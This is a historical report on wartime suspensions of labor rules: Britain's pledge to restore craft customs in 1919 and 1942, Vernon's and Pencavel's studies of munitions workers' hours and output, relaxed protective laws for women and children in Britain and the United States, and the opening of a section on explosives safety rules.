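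When the fighting stopped in November 1918, the government set up a committee of employers and trade unionists to advise on restoration. The employers argued that they had given up customs too and should get them back. According to Rubin, the unions asked when anyone had promised the employers this, and declined to discuss it. Some officials and politicians doubted that full restoration was wise. But strikes were spreading in early 1919, and an MP cited the unrest when he asked what the government was doing about its pledge. He was told that a bill was on the way (Hansard, 1919).

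The Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act became law on August 15, 1919, under a government that the TUC, the British union federation, describes as dominated by Conservatives. Employers had two months to restore any practice they had abandoned because of the war, and then had to keep it for a year. The munitions tribunals stayed open to enforce this. The Act gave unions a right to the return of workshop customs, although Wikipedia's *Restoration of Pre-War Practices Act 1919* describes it as giving returning soldiers their old jobs back. Some soldiers did benefit, and many women lost their jobs.

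### How far the practices returned

In engineering, the old customs largely came back, at least formally. Rubin cites a history of Clyde industry that counted only 25 complaints. There may have been so few because employers complied, or because workers saw little point in complaining.

The disputes that led to legal action give some support to the second reading. In 1920, a Yorkshire official of the engineers' union took the firm Smith, Barker & Willson to the tribunals. An appeal judge sent the case back to the local tribunal, which fined the firm £50. In Glasgow, the woodcutting machinists' union accused a packing-box manufacturer of keeping women in work that men had done before the war, but the employer won in February 1921. After a Scottish appeal judge ruled against another union's reading of the Act, the Ministry of Labour's most senior official conceded privately that the decision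 was "not in harmony with the promises" made to the unions. One union representative told a tribunal that his members could not follow the legal subtleties and simply thought the pledge was being broken.

Rubin's title calls the law a bargaining weapon, and a union could use the right to restoration as one without going to a tribunal, by offering to leave a custom suspended in return for something it wanted more. In 1917 the *Glasgow Herald* reported that one speaker looked on the prewar conditions with "loathing and disgust" and wanted to barter them for better ones. Such leverage works only while the employer has something to fear. Rubin traces the background of the 1922 national engineering lockout to the disputes over restoration. By then a slump had put many engineers out of work. The employers shut out the union's members for three months and forced the union to accept management's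 authority over the workshop.

Historians have explained the restoration of 1919 in different ways. Cole credited the unions, whose wartime campaigning persuaded employers to take the easiest course. W. J. Reader, the historian of the Weir engineering group, made the stronger claim that employers in the west of Scotland chose the old ways rather than fight skilled men over new mass-production machinery, and so put themselves at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. Rubin notes that this is at odds with Cole's account.

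Union strength explains why a government with little enthusiasm for the old customs passed the Act, but it explains less convincingly why restoration caused so little trouble in the workshops. The army stopped needing shells in November 1918, and by December 1 the cabinet was already reading about workers' anger at how fast the munitions factories were discharging them. The duty to restore took effect only in October 1919. By then much of the repetitive work that factories had hired dilutees to do had disappeared, so employers were often promising to give back jobs they no longer wanted anyone else to do.

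The legal wording probably mattered least. It gave the unions a deadline and a tribunal, but the fines were small, and officials struggled to decide whether the Act applied to buses, banks or hotels.

In house building, by contrast, demand was high after the war and skilled men were scarce. In 1921 the government asked the building unions to accept 50,000 dilutees and offered £5 for each, according to *The Housing Scheme*, an article in a socialist party's paper. The article predicted that most trade unionists would refuse, because they remembered years of casual work and feared a glut of labor. Organized workers could therefore defend a skill rule even when demand was strong, if they thought it would not last.

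### The promise of 1942

Unions relaxed their customs again in the Second World War, on the same promise that they would be restored. Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour and a former union leader, presented a new restoration bill in December 1941 (Hansard, 1941), and Parliament passed it in February 1942. The Act was in some ways stronger than its predecessor. It required employers to restore their prewar practices within two months of the end of the "war period" and maintain them for 18 months instead of a year. A factory founded during the war would have to adopt the customs of the most similar prewar firm. Employers and unions could waive any of these requirements by written agreement.

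The minister had to name the date on which the war period ended. In December 1946 Bevin's successor, George Isaacs, announced that he would choose a day in December 1947 and said he was honoring the pledge (Hansard, 1946). He never named the day. In February 1948 Prime Minister Clement Attlee told the Commons that the government had postponed the date to the end of that year, on the advice of a council of employers and unions (Hansard, 1948). Further postponements followed, each with the consent of employers and unions.

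By 1950, the delay had become a reason not to restore prewar practices. John Grimston, a Conservative MP, warned in Hansard (1950) that after 11 years there would be endless argument about what the practice of 1939 had been. Isaacs answered that only recorded practices counted, and only if the unions claimed them back. Less than three weeks later, in the November debate in Hansard (1950), he said that employers and unions had reported very few of them to his ministry's local offices. If both statements were right, most of the customs could no longer be restored.

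Women were still doing former men's work in engineering and passenger transport, and less skilled workers still held craftsmen's jobs. The unions had taken in many of these workers, so demanding restoration would have divided their own members. Isaacs saw no desire on either side to go back.

A second Act, in 1950, removed the annual deadline and let the government bring the duty into force whenever it chose. An opposition MP, Malcolm McCorquodale, said this put the customs into cold storage and hoped they would stay there. In the Lords, Lord Altrincham said the bill's real purpose was "to validate the non-restoration" of the old practices (Hansard, 1950).

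The comparison with 1919 suggests that a statutory promise is not enough to restore suspended customs. The 1942 law was at least as firm as the 1919 one, and the unions were strong, but full employment had removed much of the reason for wanting the customs back. Industry was also still using the workers whom the suspension had let in, whereas in late 1919 it mostly was not. A human-operation rule suspended in a crisis would face the same difficulty if the machines that replaced the operators kept working well afterward. The difficulty might be worse, because the people with an interest in restoring the rule would have left the control room, and their knowledge of the job would be fading.

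The government never issued the order that would have brought the duty into force. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission's *Statute Law Revision Twelfth Report* (1985) concluded that the legislation "never became operative" and that industry had changed too much for it to be activated. The commissions consulted the employers' confederation and the TUC and knew of no objection to repeal. Parliament repealed both Acts 44 years after making the promise, through the *Statute Law (Repeals) Act 1986*.

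## Working-hours limits: output and fatigue in munitions factories

Britain relaxed its limits on working hours in 1914, some months before it opened skilled jobs to less skilled workers, a practice known as dilution. The effect of longer hours on output is much easier to measure than the effect of dilution, because investigators counted what the same people made in weeks of different lengths.

Before the war, the Factory Acts limited the hours of women and people under 18. Men's hours depended mostly on custom and union agreements, which usually set a week of 53 or 54 hours in engineering. When war broke out, the government suspended the hours regulations in plants making war material, and Sunday work returned. *The Productivity of Working Hours* (Pencavel, 2014) reports that weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common for men and that some worked more than 100. In a survey of eight arms factories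 in early 1916, more than a third of the men over 40 still worked 70 to 100 hours. Most of the 1,326 women in another survey worked more than 60 hours.

In September 1915, a Home Office minister assured Parliament that the government was not encouraging unrestricted hours and that employers needed permission for any relaxation of the Factory Acts (Hansard, 1915). By then, accumulated fatigue was reducing munitions workers' productivity, according to *Manual Work, Technology, and Industrial Health, 1918-39*.

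### The Health of Munition Workers Committee

That same month, the Minister of Munitions appointed the Health of Munition Workers Committee to advise on fatigue, working hours and anything else that affected workers' health and efficiency. Sir George Newman, a doctor, chaired it, and its members included physiologists, factory inspectors and a Labour MP. They visited factories, questioned managers and workers, and later commissioned studies of output.

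The committee's first memorandum, from November 1915, dealt with Sunday work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reprinted it with several later ones in *Hours, Fatigue, and Health in British Munition Factories* (1917). Many employers told the committee that seven days' work produced only six days' output. One firm had cut its scheduled week from 78½ hours to 65½ and found that the average time its men worked rose slightly, from 59½ hours to 60. Under the old schedule they had been missing almost a quarter of their time. The committee concluded that continuous work was not worthwhile except for quite short periods, and recommended limiting Sunday work to emergencies, repairs and jobs such as tending furnaces.

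In January 1916, the committee proposed weekly limits, although it still had little evidence beyond opinion. Some employers insisted that nobody could work effectively for more than 48 hours a week, while others, who ran 15-hour days, were just as sure that shortening them would reduce output. The committee took a middle course, recommending that men average no more than 65 to 67 hours, including overtime, and that women return to the normal legal limit of 60 as soon as practicable. Boys could work as long as men, though employers should try to keep those under 16 to 60 hours. The committee preferred extra shifts to overtime and accepted that wartime shifts would include night work, even for women, although an international convention had barred them from it in peacetime.

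These limits were high for a committee worried about fatigue. By April 1918 the committee had results from its own investigators, and in its final report that month it said that the hours it had provisionally recommended two years earlier were too long and that factories could reduce them without losing output.

### Vernon's counts

H. M. Vernon, an Oxford physiologist, spent a vacation in 1915 working in a Birmingham shell factory before he volunteered his services to the committee. He chose repetitive jobs that paid piece rates, so he could determine workers' output from the factory's wage records. He then calculated the hours they had actually worked, excluding absences and late starts, and their output per hour before and after management changed the schedule.

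His fullest early record covered about 100 women who turned aluminum fuse bodies, the casings of the devices that set off shells. They stood at lathes all day and made seven cuts in each piece. In the six weeks before Christmas 1915, they averaged 68.2 hours of actual work a week. The following spring, on a shorter schedule, they averaged 59.7 hours, but their hourly output was 23 percent higher. They therefore produced 8 percent more each week in 8½ fewer hours.

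Vernon considered whether the women had become more skilled. He compared those who had done the job for months with newer workers and found almost no difference in hourly output in either period. The machines, tools and metal had not changed.

The improvement took time. In the first two weeks after management cut the schedule in January, the women worked no faster and their weekly output fell to 6,591. *Industrial Fatigue and Efficiency* (Vernon, 1921), which follows the same jobs for longer, reports that the women took 17 weeks to settle at a new speed after Sunday work ended. Tinplate workers who moved from eight-hour to six-hour shifts took about two months to speed up fully, but slowed down almost at once when they went back to eight. A manager who tried shorter hours for only a month could easily have concluded that they reduced output.

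Some of the gain came from steadier rather than faster work. The fuse turners took about 90 minutes of unofficial rest on 12-hour shifts, including late starts and early finishes, but 65 minutes on 10-hour shifts. Vernon thought merely standing in a noisy factory used up energy, so a shorter day left more for the job.

How much workers gained from shorter hours also depended on whether they or the machine set the pace. By 1921, Vernon had these results for four jobs on fuses:

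| Job | Control over pace | Actual hours a week, before and after | Change in weekly output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men cutting screw threads by hand ("sizing") | Complete | 58.2 to 50.4 | +19% |
| Women turning fuse bodies | Considerable | 66.0 to 47.5 | +13% |
| Women milling screw threads | About a fifth of the time | 64.9 to 48.1 | −1% |
| Youths boring top caps | Almost none | 70.6 to 54.5 | −7% |

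Even the youths, whose semi-automatic machines ran at a fixed speed, produced 21 percent more per hour because they kept the machines supplied more steadily. This gain did not make up for working 16 fewer hours.

Other workers produced more when their hours went up. Vernon's 1916 memorandum, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics reprint, describes 23 men who bored out shells. When their actual work rose from about 48 hours a week to about 60, they kept up nearly the same hourly rate for three weeks, so their weekly output rose by about a quarter. After that, shortages of material made the record unreliable. Men on a lighter turning job worked at the same hourly rate in weeks of 49, 53 and 64 hours. Vernon estimated that the most productive week was 56 hours or less for the men sizing fuse bodies, but 70 or more for the youths on automatic machines. In his later book he lowered the figure for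 sizing to about 50.

### Pencavel's curve

Nearly a century later, Pencavel reanalyzed Vernon's records, using 122 weekly observations of a group's average hours and output. Of these, 56 were for women turning fuse bodies, 26 for women milling screw threads, 31 for men sizing fuse bodies and nine for youths boring top caps. Weekly hours ranged from 24 to 72.5 and averaged 51. Most earlier studies had compared output only before and after a single change in hours, so they could not show whether the effect depended on the original length of the week.

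Pencavel started from the idea that a worker's effective labor, L, is effort per hour, E, multiplied by hours, H:

L = E × H

If effort per hour is constant, 10 percent more hours supply 10 percent more labor. But effort may itself depend on hours. In the simplest case it falls steadily as the week gets longer, so that E = a₀ + a₁H, where a₁ is negative. Then:

L = a₀H + a₁H²

The second term is a loss that grows with the square of hours. It matters little at first, but eventually an extra hour reduces effort in the other hours by more than it adds. Nobody can observe effort directly, so Pencavel estimated the shape of the relation between hours and effort from output.

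The version he preferred has two parts that join smoothly at 49 hours. He picked that point partly because many countries adopted a 48-hour week soon after the war, and it fitted the records better than the alternatives he tried. Below 49 hours, output was proportional to hours, and each additional hour added about 126 units on Vernon's output index. Above 49, the gain was:

126 × (H − 49) − 4.53 × (H − 49)²

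By this formula, an extra hour in a 56-hour week adds only half as much output as an ordinary hour, and output peaks at about 63 hours. Seven hours of overtime beyond 49 add as much as 5.2 ordinary hours, and 14 hours of overtime add as much as seven. In a 70-hour week, the 21 hours of overtime add only as much as 5.1 ordinary hours, so people working 70 hours make no more than people working 56.

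The curve suggests that a factory could make more shells by going from 48 hours a week to 56, though each shell would take increasingly more time, and that going much further would add little or nothing. It therefore does not support the stronger claim that workers make as much in 48 hours as in 56.

### Seventy hours against forty-eight

The committee had been especially critical of Sunday work. Pencavel tested its view by adding a term for weeks with Sunday work, and estimated that having no rest day reduced output by about 10 percent for the same total hours. Adding the term also moved the estimated peak in output from 63 hours a week to 68, because part of the effect previously attributed to long hours came from having no day off.

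He then compared a 70-hour week (ten hours a day for seven days) with a 48-hour week (eight hours a day for six days). He reports that the 48-hour week yielded 1.4 percent more output than the 70-hour week.

The coefficients he prints give a different result. In the equation with the Sunday term, going from 48 hours to 70 adds about 1,537 units of output and working on Sunday subtracts 858, for a net gain of about 680 units, roughly a tenth of a normal week's output. The 1.4 percent figure appears to come from subtracting the Sunday loss from the earlier curve, which had no Sunday term and so already included some of that loss. Either result counts against the 70-hour week, which takes 46 percent more working time and removes the day of rest for at most about a tenth more output.

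### How far to trust the figures

Pencavel's estimates of the working week at which output peaked range from 63 to 68 hours, depending on the equation. These estimates are imprecise because the analysis used only 122 observations, few of them of weeks longer than 63 hours. His more cautious conclusion is that output was not very sensitive to hours once the week exceeded 60 hours.

The threshold also varied with the job. Ethel Osborne, another of the committee's investigators, recorded the hours and output of 43 women who cut the ends off rough shell forgings, some of which weighed about 140 pounds. They worked 25 to 63 hours a week. When Pencavel analyzed her records, he found that output rose roughly in proportion to hours throughout this range, with no clear break at 49 hours. Most of the women worked 45 hours or less, however, so the data are weak evidence about very long weeks. Osborne's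 hourly counts showed that output typically rose for the first four to six hours of a shift and then declined as the women tired, but they were still finishing shells in the last hours.

A more serious problem is that the output figures cover only workers who turned up, which probably makes long hours look better than they were. If a 75-hour week made some workers ill, the factory lost their production, but the output of those who remained did not fall. Vernon acknowledged that his figures described those strong enough to survive the work, since many others must have dropped out.

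Another difficulty is that many of the short weeks in Pencavel's analysis were short because of holidays, illness or missing material, so a person who works 45 hours in one such week may still be tired from the 70-hour weeks before it. Pencavel took up this problem in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016) by also relating output to hours in neighboring weeks. This lingering fatigue may help explain why Vernon's comparisons favored short hours more than the curve does. His fuse turners made 13 percent more after their actual hours fell from 66 to 47.5, whereas the curve would predict a fall in output of a tenth or more. Vernon gave workers months to adjust, but other improvements could also have raised their output over that time, and he conceded that they might account for a little of the gain.

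Piece rates made output easy to measure and, like the war, gave everyone a reason to work hard. The Munitions of War Act had also suspended the customs workers had used to hold back production. People with less at stake might tire sooner or pace themselves better.

### Sickness, errors and accidents

A change of shifts at a government ordnance factory helped test whether long hours caused sickness, because it shortened men's hours and lengthened women's. According to Vernon, the men went from 63½ hours a week to 54, and the time they lost to sickness fell from 7 percent to 4 percent. The women went from 44½ hours to 54, and their lost time rose from 2.8 percent to 4.3 percent. A bad winter or an epidemic could hardly explain both changes.

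The women's hourly output rose by 10 to 42 percent in three operations, even though their week was longer. Vernon attributed this to the men, who set the women's tools and brought their material, and had previously been too tired to do either promptly. A factory that shortened hours for most of its staff could therefore still lose output if it overworked the few people everyone else depended on.

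Other evidence on health is less clear. Among the fuse turners at the other factory, the share of weeks lost entirely to absence rose from 2.1 percent before Christmas 1915 to 5.4 percent in the following months, although the week had become shorter. Winter illness or lingering fatigue from the long weeks may have been the cause. Waldron, in *Occupational Health during the Second World War*, cites research showing that death rates among some groups of manual workers fell during the First World War, mainly because they ate better. Factory canteens contributed to this, as the committee had hoped. Better food may have hidden some of the harm from long hours, but the falling death rates make it hard to argue that workers' health generally collapsed.

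Tired people also make more mistakes, which a count of finished pieces can miss. Vernon quotes a study of four typesetters whose errors nearly tripled between the second and fourth hours of the morning, while their output fell by only 17 percent. Control room operators produce nothing that a manager can count, so if a government lifted their hours limits, the first sign of fatigue might be a missed alarm.

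The link between long hours and accidents is harder to establish from the munitions factories, because inexperience, poor lighting and the speed of production also affected injury rates. Modern records allow better comparisons. Pencavel cites a study by Dembe and colleagues (2005) of more than 10,000 American workers between 1987 and 2000. After adjusting for several other differences, they found that injury rates were 37 percent higher for people who worked at least 12 hours a day than for other workers, and 23 percent higher for those who worked at least 60 hours a week. People who take such jobs may differ in ways the researchers could not measure, but the result fits what employers reported in wartime.

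In the United States, J. Douglas Brown and Helen Baker surveyed arms manufacturers for a report published in March 1942, which Pencavel summarizes. Managers were generally content with 48 hours a week, and many were dissatisfied with schedules of 50 to 58. At 60 hours or more, they reported lower productivity and more absences, accidents and resignations. These were managers' judgments, without the detailed output records that Vernon had used, but the threshold was almost the same in a different country and a different war.

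### Why the long hours lasted

By 1914 employers had some evidence that shorter hours could sustain output. William Mather had cut the week at his Salford ironworks from 53 hours to 48 in 1893 and judged it a success, and the government had then shortened hours at the Woolwich Arsenal and other state works. Most private employers doubted Mather's findings. The economist John Hicks later suggested that it had probably never occurred to most of them that they could shorten hours and maintain output.

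Early in the war, long hours seemed the natural response because the army needed shells immediately. The committee compared employers' initial pace to a sprint in a short race. Overtime probably did help at first, as it did for the men boring out shells, but employers made the mistake of continuing it for months, by which time workers had slowed down. Workers took weeks to speed up again after hours were cut, so a factory had to accept a temporary loss before it saw any benefit, and few managers would choose to do that during a shell shortage.

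Pay also helped keep hours long. Sunday work often earned double wages, and some employers told the committee that their workers had pushed them into it. A tired worker on piece rates who produced little in the last hour also cost little in wages, although the factory still paid for light, heat and supervision. Competition made it difficult for one firm to cut hours alone, and the committee suggested that the government might have to restrict hours at all controlled establishments at once.

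Some workers were also very hard to replace. Men who made tools and gauges or set up machines had at one time commonly worked up to 90 hours a week. The committee wanted to put them on shifts, but this required more skilled men, and dilution could supply them only gradually. Shortages of workers, supervisors, housing and transport made it hard to introduce eight-hour shifts for men in general.

Government policy was also inconsistent. In March 1916, four months after the committee's advice on Sunday work, Hansard (1916) records a peer's complaint that there was still a great deal of overwork. That May, in Hansard's *Sunday Labour*, a munitions minister said his department was regularly taking action to reduce it. But as the army prepared for the Battle of the Somme that summer, the same ministry let two factories replace eight-hour shifts with 12-hour ones, and factories often postponed or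 canceled holidays. In September, the Home Office based a general order on the committee's January recommendations.

In April 1917, the month the United States entered the war, its Council of National Defense asked for the committee's reports, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reprinted them. By then the president could suspend the eight-hour day on government contracts.

In April 1940, a British MP asked whether the government would appoint a similar committee for the new war, so that long hours would not damage output again. The Home Secretary replied that the earlier committee's successor, the Industrial Health Research Board, was still at work and had just issued a special report (Hansard, 1940). Within weeks, Germany had overrun France, and many British munitions factories returned to a seven-day week for a time.

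## Protective labor laws for women and minors

Protective labor laws applied only to women or minors, setting maximum hours, banning night work or closing dangerous trades to them. Many countries had such laws, including Britain, whose Factory Acts limited hours.

American courts helped confine such laws to women. In 1905 the Supreme Court struck down a New York limit on bakers' hours, but three years later it upheld an Oregon limit for women. According to Annenberg Classroom, the Court ruled differently because of the workers' sex, since people then saw the roles of men and women as fundamentally different. Beyer (1932), in *History of Labor Legislation for Women in Three States*, found that the mostly male unions supported these laws because they hoped to win the same shorter hours for men. In a few trades they wanted to keep women out. New York's metal polishers secured an 1899 law that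 barred women from running polishing and buffing machines.

A wartime suspension could therefore expose a woman to exhausting hours, let her into a better-paid job, or do both at once.

### The First World War

The war brought women back to night work in British factories after nearly a century in which they had done almost none, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment of Women and Juveniles in Great Britain During the War* (1917). The Health of Munition Workers Committee tried to reduce the harm through rest breaks, meals and female supervisors. The government also relaxed the limits for workers under 18. A 1901 law had limited them to 60 hours a week and, with some exceptions for boys, banned night and Sunday work. In wartime their weeks often reached 67 hours, and night work was common. The committee advised employers to put girls under 18 and boys under 16 on nights only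 if they could find nobody else.

In August 1917 the president of Britain's Board of Education admitted that some 600,000 children under 14 had started work prematurely over three years because child labor and school attendance laws had been relaxed. Two months later the Board of Trade said that 90,000 boys had left school for work. *Economic Effects of the World War upon Women and Children* (Andrews and Hobbs, 1921) reports both figures. The two departments were presumably counting different things, and the government seems to have had no reliable total.

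New York came close to letting officials suspend every labor law in the state. Soon after the United States entered the war in April 1917, Senator Elon Brown introduced a bill that would have allowed the state's industrial commission to do so, under certain conditions, until the war ended. Seventeen organizations held a protest meeting, but both houses passed the bill by overwhelming majorities. Some legislators thought it unwise but voted for it because they feared being called unpatriotic. At a public hearing, manufacturers and three of the five industrial commissioners supported the bill, while nearly every civic and welfare group concerned with working women and children opposed it.

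Governor Charles Whitman vetoed the bill in June. He argued that New York should learn from the mistakes of countries that had suspended their labor laws, and that workers should not have to fear that the war's burdens would fall on those least able to bear them. The veto shows that a government could refuse to suspend labor laws in wartime, but it is weak evidence of what Whitman would have done in a severe shortage, because he also said he foresaw no emergency before the next session that would justify a suspension. Brown tried again in 1918 and failed.

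Massachusetts chose a system of permits, a form of waiver. Union leaders feared "wholesale nullification of the laws" unless they made some concessions, so they helped negotiate a defense act in 1917. The act created a committee of the state labor commissioner, two employers' representatives and two workers' representatives. An employer could ask the committee to suspend any labor law that interfered with urgent war work, and the committee invited the interested parties to a hearing. In its first year it received 145 applications and granted 65, mostly for women's overtime. The committee grew stricter as federal agencies urged states to maintain peacetime standards. Beyer reports that most supporters of labor laws thought the committee should never have existed but agreed that it had little effect on standards.

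### American women's hours in the Second World War

In World War II, more states accepted the power that New York had earlier refused. In January 1942, the Secretary of Labor recommended an eight-hour day and a 48-hour week. According to *Wartime Child Labor* (McConnell, 1945), she accepted that states might have to relax their standards while factories converted to war production, but not for children under 16. A number of states passed laws that year allowing longer hours for women. New York now granted dispensations from its labor laws, at first only for workers aged 18 or over. By December 1944, states had also made numerous changes, many of them wartime measures, to their rules on matters such as heavy lifting and prohibited jobs, according to the Women's Bureau (1945), a federal agency.

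A federal law covering government contracts worth more than $10,000 set a minimum working age of 18 for girls and 16 for boys. At the request of the Secretary of War, the Secretary of Labor lowered the girls' minimum to 16 for war contractors, with restrictions on the girls' hours and the work they could do.

### Child labor in the United States

In the spring of 1940, just under 900,000 Americans aged 14 to 17 had jobs. By April 1943, about 2.5 million did, and that July, during the school vacation, the number reached roughly five million. Two in five 14- and 15-year-olds were then working.

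Most of the state laws that allowed longer hours in 1941 and 1942 excluded anyone under 18. By 1943 the armed forces had taken millions of men, and states began to relax the rules for minors as well. Six states passed general acts that allowed officials to relax these rules, and only New York's excluded children under 16. That year, 19 states relaxed some standard for children under 16, and 23 did so for those aged 16 and 17. Most of these changes were to last only for the war.

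Federal law was relaxed less. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 set a minimum age of 16 for factories producing goods for interstate commerce, and McConnell credits it with keeping many younger children out of factory work. The government made narrow exceptions elsewhere, such as letting children of 14 and 15 cut fruit in drying yards outside school hours and those of 16 and 17 do some of the less dangerous jobs in logging and sawmills.

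Many employers broke the rules without asking for relief. Federal inspectors found about 4,000 minors working illegally in the year to June 1942, nearly 1,200 of them under 14, according to the Children's Bureau's *Wartime Employment of Boys and Girls Under 18* (1943). *Child Labor During W.W. II* (Collier's, 1943) reported an increase of 132 percent that year. But the number of 14- to 17-year-olds who obtained work certificates also more than doubled between 1940 and 1941, so the rise in violations may reflect growth in the number of young workers more than worse behavior by employers. The rise also came before most of the state relaxations, so those laws cannot have caused it.

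More than three times as many 14- and 15-year-olds left school for work in the second half of 1942 as in the same months of 1940, according to incomplete certificate reports. Others worked while still in school. At one boys' school, about 2,000 pupils had jobs, and nearly 400 of them worked at least 35 hours a week.

The Children's Bureau described individual injuries but gave no national rate. A 13-year-old doing odd jobs in a bakery died after his arm caught in a dough mixer he was cleaning. A 15-year-old working the night shift at a laundry lost an arm in a mangle, a machine that presses sheets between rollers. Most states already barred children under 14 from factory and commercial jobs, so the bakery was probably breaking the law rather than using a waiver.

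### Britain's orders under the Factories Act

Section 80 of the *Factories Act 1937* let the minister suspend the rules on women's and young people's hours at a particular factory after an accident, a breakdown or another unforeseen emergency. He could suspend them only as far as necessary to avoid serious interference with the factory's ordinary working, and he could not override a law that gave effect to an international convention on the employment of women or young people. After war broke out in 1939, the government also granted relief from these rules under emergency Defence Regulations.

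At first, the British Home Office relaxed the legal limits on work by women and minors cautiously. By April 6, 1940 it had granted 3,503 orders, and 2,616 factories still had one in force. Only 57 orders allowed women to work at night, according to an official report from early that year recorded in Hansard. The Home Office allowed no night work for girls under 18 or boys under 16, whereas boys of 14 had worked nights in the previous war. It had issued 439 orders letting factories employ children under 16 for more than the legal 44 hours a week, but 312 of them had ended without renewal by February.

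The German advance in May 1940 made the government more willing to relax limits on working hours. On May 30 the Home Secretary said that young people must be allowed to work longer than in peacetime (Hansard, 1940). By mid-June, firms were applying to their local factory inspector for permission, and the inspector had to consider the workers' safety and health (Hansard, 1940). By November, a general order for engineering and similar works covered most of the departures from the limits. Ernest Bevin, the Minister of Labour, told an MP that these varied too much between factories for him to list them (Hansard, 1940).

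The number of premises with relaxed hours rose from about 6,500 at the end of 1940 to 19,000 at the end of 1942. In Hansard's *Women and Young Persons Hours of Work*, Bevin added that many of these arrangements affected only women over 18 and the authorized hours were often shorter than the ordinary law allowed. Some firms presumably wanted permission to run shifts at unusual times rather than to work people longer.

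### Permits and compliance

Even the later British general order for engineering, issued in May 1941, required each factory to get written permission. Officials could refuse it, and the ordinary law still applied to factories without it. Under a blanket suspension, each employer could have decided how far to depart from the rule. The Massachusetts committee granted fewer than half of the applications it received in its first year, which suggests that many employers would have used a blanket suspension where the committee saw no need.

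Permits clearly limited how many employers could lawfully depart from the rules, but their effect on unlawful departures is much less certain. In May 1940, the Home Office said that prosecutions were close to the level of recent years, but the number of prosecutions depends on how often inspectors visit and what they choose to prosecute. Britain had just over 300 inspectors at the start of that year (Hansard, 1940) for about 240,000 factory premises. The Home Office knew which factories had orders, but not how many women and young people were working under them.

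Some officials also declined to enforce rules that were still in effect. An MP complained that the education committee in Westmorland, a rural English county, was willing to overlook the absence of schoolchildren of any age who were working on farms. No permit system could record such leniency. A rule requiring human operators at grid control rooms would cover far fewer workplaces, so a regulator could more realistically inspect each one that had a waiver.

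### Protection or exclusion

Supporters of protective laws argued that women and children had little power to refuse dangerous or exhausting work. This argument was strongest for children. In the British debate of May 1940, the Labour MP George Ridley said that adults of both sexes should defend themselves mainly through unions, but that young people could not. The long hours that American schoolchildren worked support his point.

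The same laws could also be a barrier for adult women. The National Woman's Party opposed women-only laws in New York because they interfered with equality at work. Women in the skilled printing trade there sought freedom from the ban on night work and eventually won it. Gotham Center's *Working Against Type* notes that canning companies, which relied on cheap female labor, already had a seasonal exemption from the protective laws.

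The coalition that defeated Brown's bill also extended hours limits to jobs that women had entered during the war. New York regulated women messengers in 1918 and transit workers in 1919. Women transit workers protested that the law unfairly restricted them. According to the magazine Ms., Governor Al Smith defended it by citing medical authorities who considered night work harmful to women.

Wartime pay gives some support to the women who objected to hours limits that applied only to them. The International Labour Office's *The War and Women's Employment* (1946) reports that women's average wages in Britain rose from a little under half of men's in 1914 to rather more than two-thirds at the end of the war. Andrews and Hobbs thought the better food and lodging that higher wages bought did much to help women endure the work. But dilution and new minimum wages also raised women's pay, so the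 relaxation of hours laws explains only part of the increase. Better pay also did not make long night shifts safe. An hours limit covering both sexes could have protected women without giving employers a reason to prefer men.

### What happened to the rules

After the First World War, Britain kept a milder form of the wartime shift system. Under a 1920 law (Irish Statute Book, *Employment of women and young persons in shifts*), the government could authorize shifts averaging no more than eight hours, between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. on most weekdays, if the employer and a majority of the workers applied together. In Massachusetts, the legal limit for women fell from 54 hours a week to 48 in 1919, so the wartime permits had not led to a permanently weaker rule.

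Britain's wartime order allowing exceptions to the laws on women's and young people's working hours was still in force in May 1947, but fewer than 400 factories had permission to use it, compared with about 15,000 during the war (Hansard, 1947). The hours laws had remained the default throughout, so they applied again to any factory whose permission ended, whereas unions had to claim back the craft customs.

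American officials also treated the wartime changes as temporary. The Women's Bureau's *Summary of State labor laws for women* (1946) omitted them from its account of basic standards. The federal minimum age of 16 for factory work outlasted the war.

Women's hours laws disappeared decades later, as a result of laws against sex discrimination. In the United States, federal regulators and courts concluded in the late 1960s and early 1970s that the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned sex discrimination, overrode them. Britain's Parliament abolished the limits on women's hours in a 1986 sex discrimination law and removed most of those for 16- and 17-year-olds in 1989. The wars may have contributed indirectly by changing opinions about what women could do. Andrews wrote in 1920 that nobody who had seen women's war work still doubted their skill at many tasks once reserved for men.

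## Explosives rules: munitions plant and port disasters

Limits on working hours and age mostly protect workers, but explosives rules also protect the neighbors, because a large store of explosives can kill people a mile away. Before four disasters of the two world wars, at Silvertown, Halifax, Bombay and Port Chicago, the authorities had relaxed, ignored or never applied such a rule.

### Distance, quantity and handling

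The main safeguard is distance. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the weight of explosive:

D = k × W^(1/3)

D is the distance, W is the weight and k depends on how much damage is acceptable. For large stores near ordinary houses, modern NATO guidance sets k at about 22, with D in meters and W in kilograms. A store of 8,000 kilograms should be about 440 meters from the nearest house, and a store of a million kilograms about 2,200 meters. Houses at these distances would lose windows but should not collapse.

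Britain was regulating where people stored explosives by 1719, and a major explosion in 1864 led to its Explosives Act of 1875, according to *The American Table of Distances* (Hopler, 2007). American manufacturers compiled a table of safe distances in 1910 from records of past explosions. A version printed in eCode360's *Distances for Storage of Explosives* applies only to manufacture and permanent storage, not to transport or temporary handling, so ports needed separate rules.

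Quantity limits cap how much can explode at once, and gaps between stacks help stop one from setting off the next. Trained handlers are less likely to drop or strike sensitive explosives. Cargo rules keep explosives away from anything that burns easily, and harbor rules keep ships carrying explosives away from towns and other vessels.

Each safeguard uses something scarce in wartime. Distance requires land and often a new plant or pier, which may take months to build. Smaller loads mean more trips, and separating cargoes wastes space in a ship. Rapid expansion leaves fewer experienced people to train each newcomer. Unlike careful handling, distance still protects the neighbors after someone has made a mistake.

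### When a relaxed rule is to blame

To attribute an explosion to the earlier relaxation of a rule, an investigator has to establish that the rule covered the activity, that someone in authority had lifted it or tolerated breaches, and that following it would have prevented the explosion or reduced the deaths. The investigator has to consider the cause and the death toll separately, because a smoking ban affects whether a cargo catches fire, while distance affects how many people die if it explodes.

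Explosions also happen when people follow the rules. After ammunition blew up in 1950 at Bedenham, a naval depot in southern England, a minister told Parliament that staff had been properly observing the regulations, according to Hansard (1950). But the authorities suspected sabotage, so the explosion may not have been an accident.

### Silvertown, 1917

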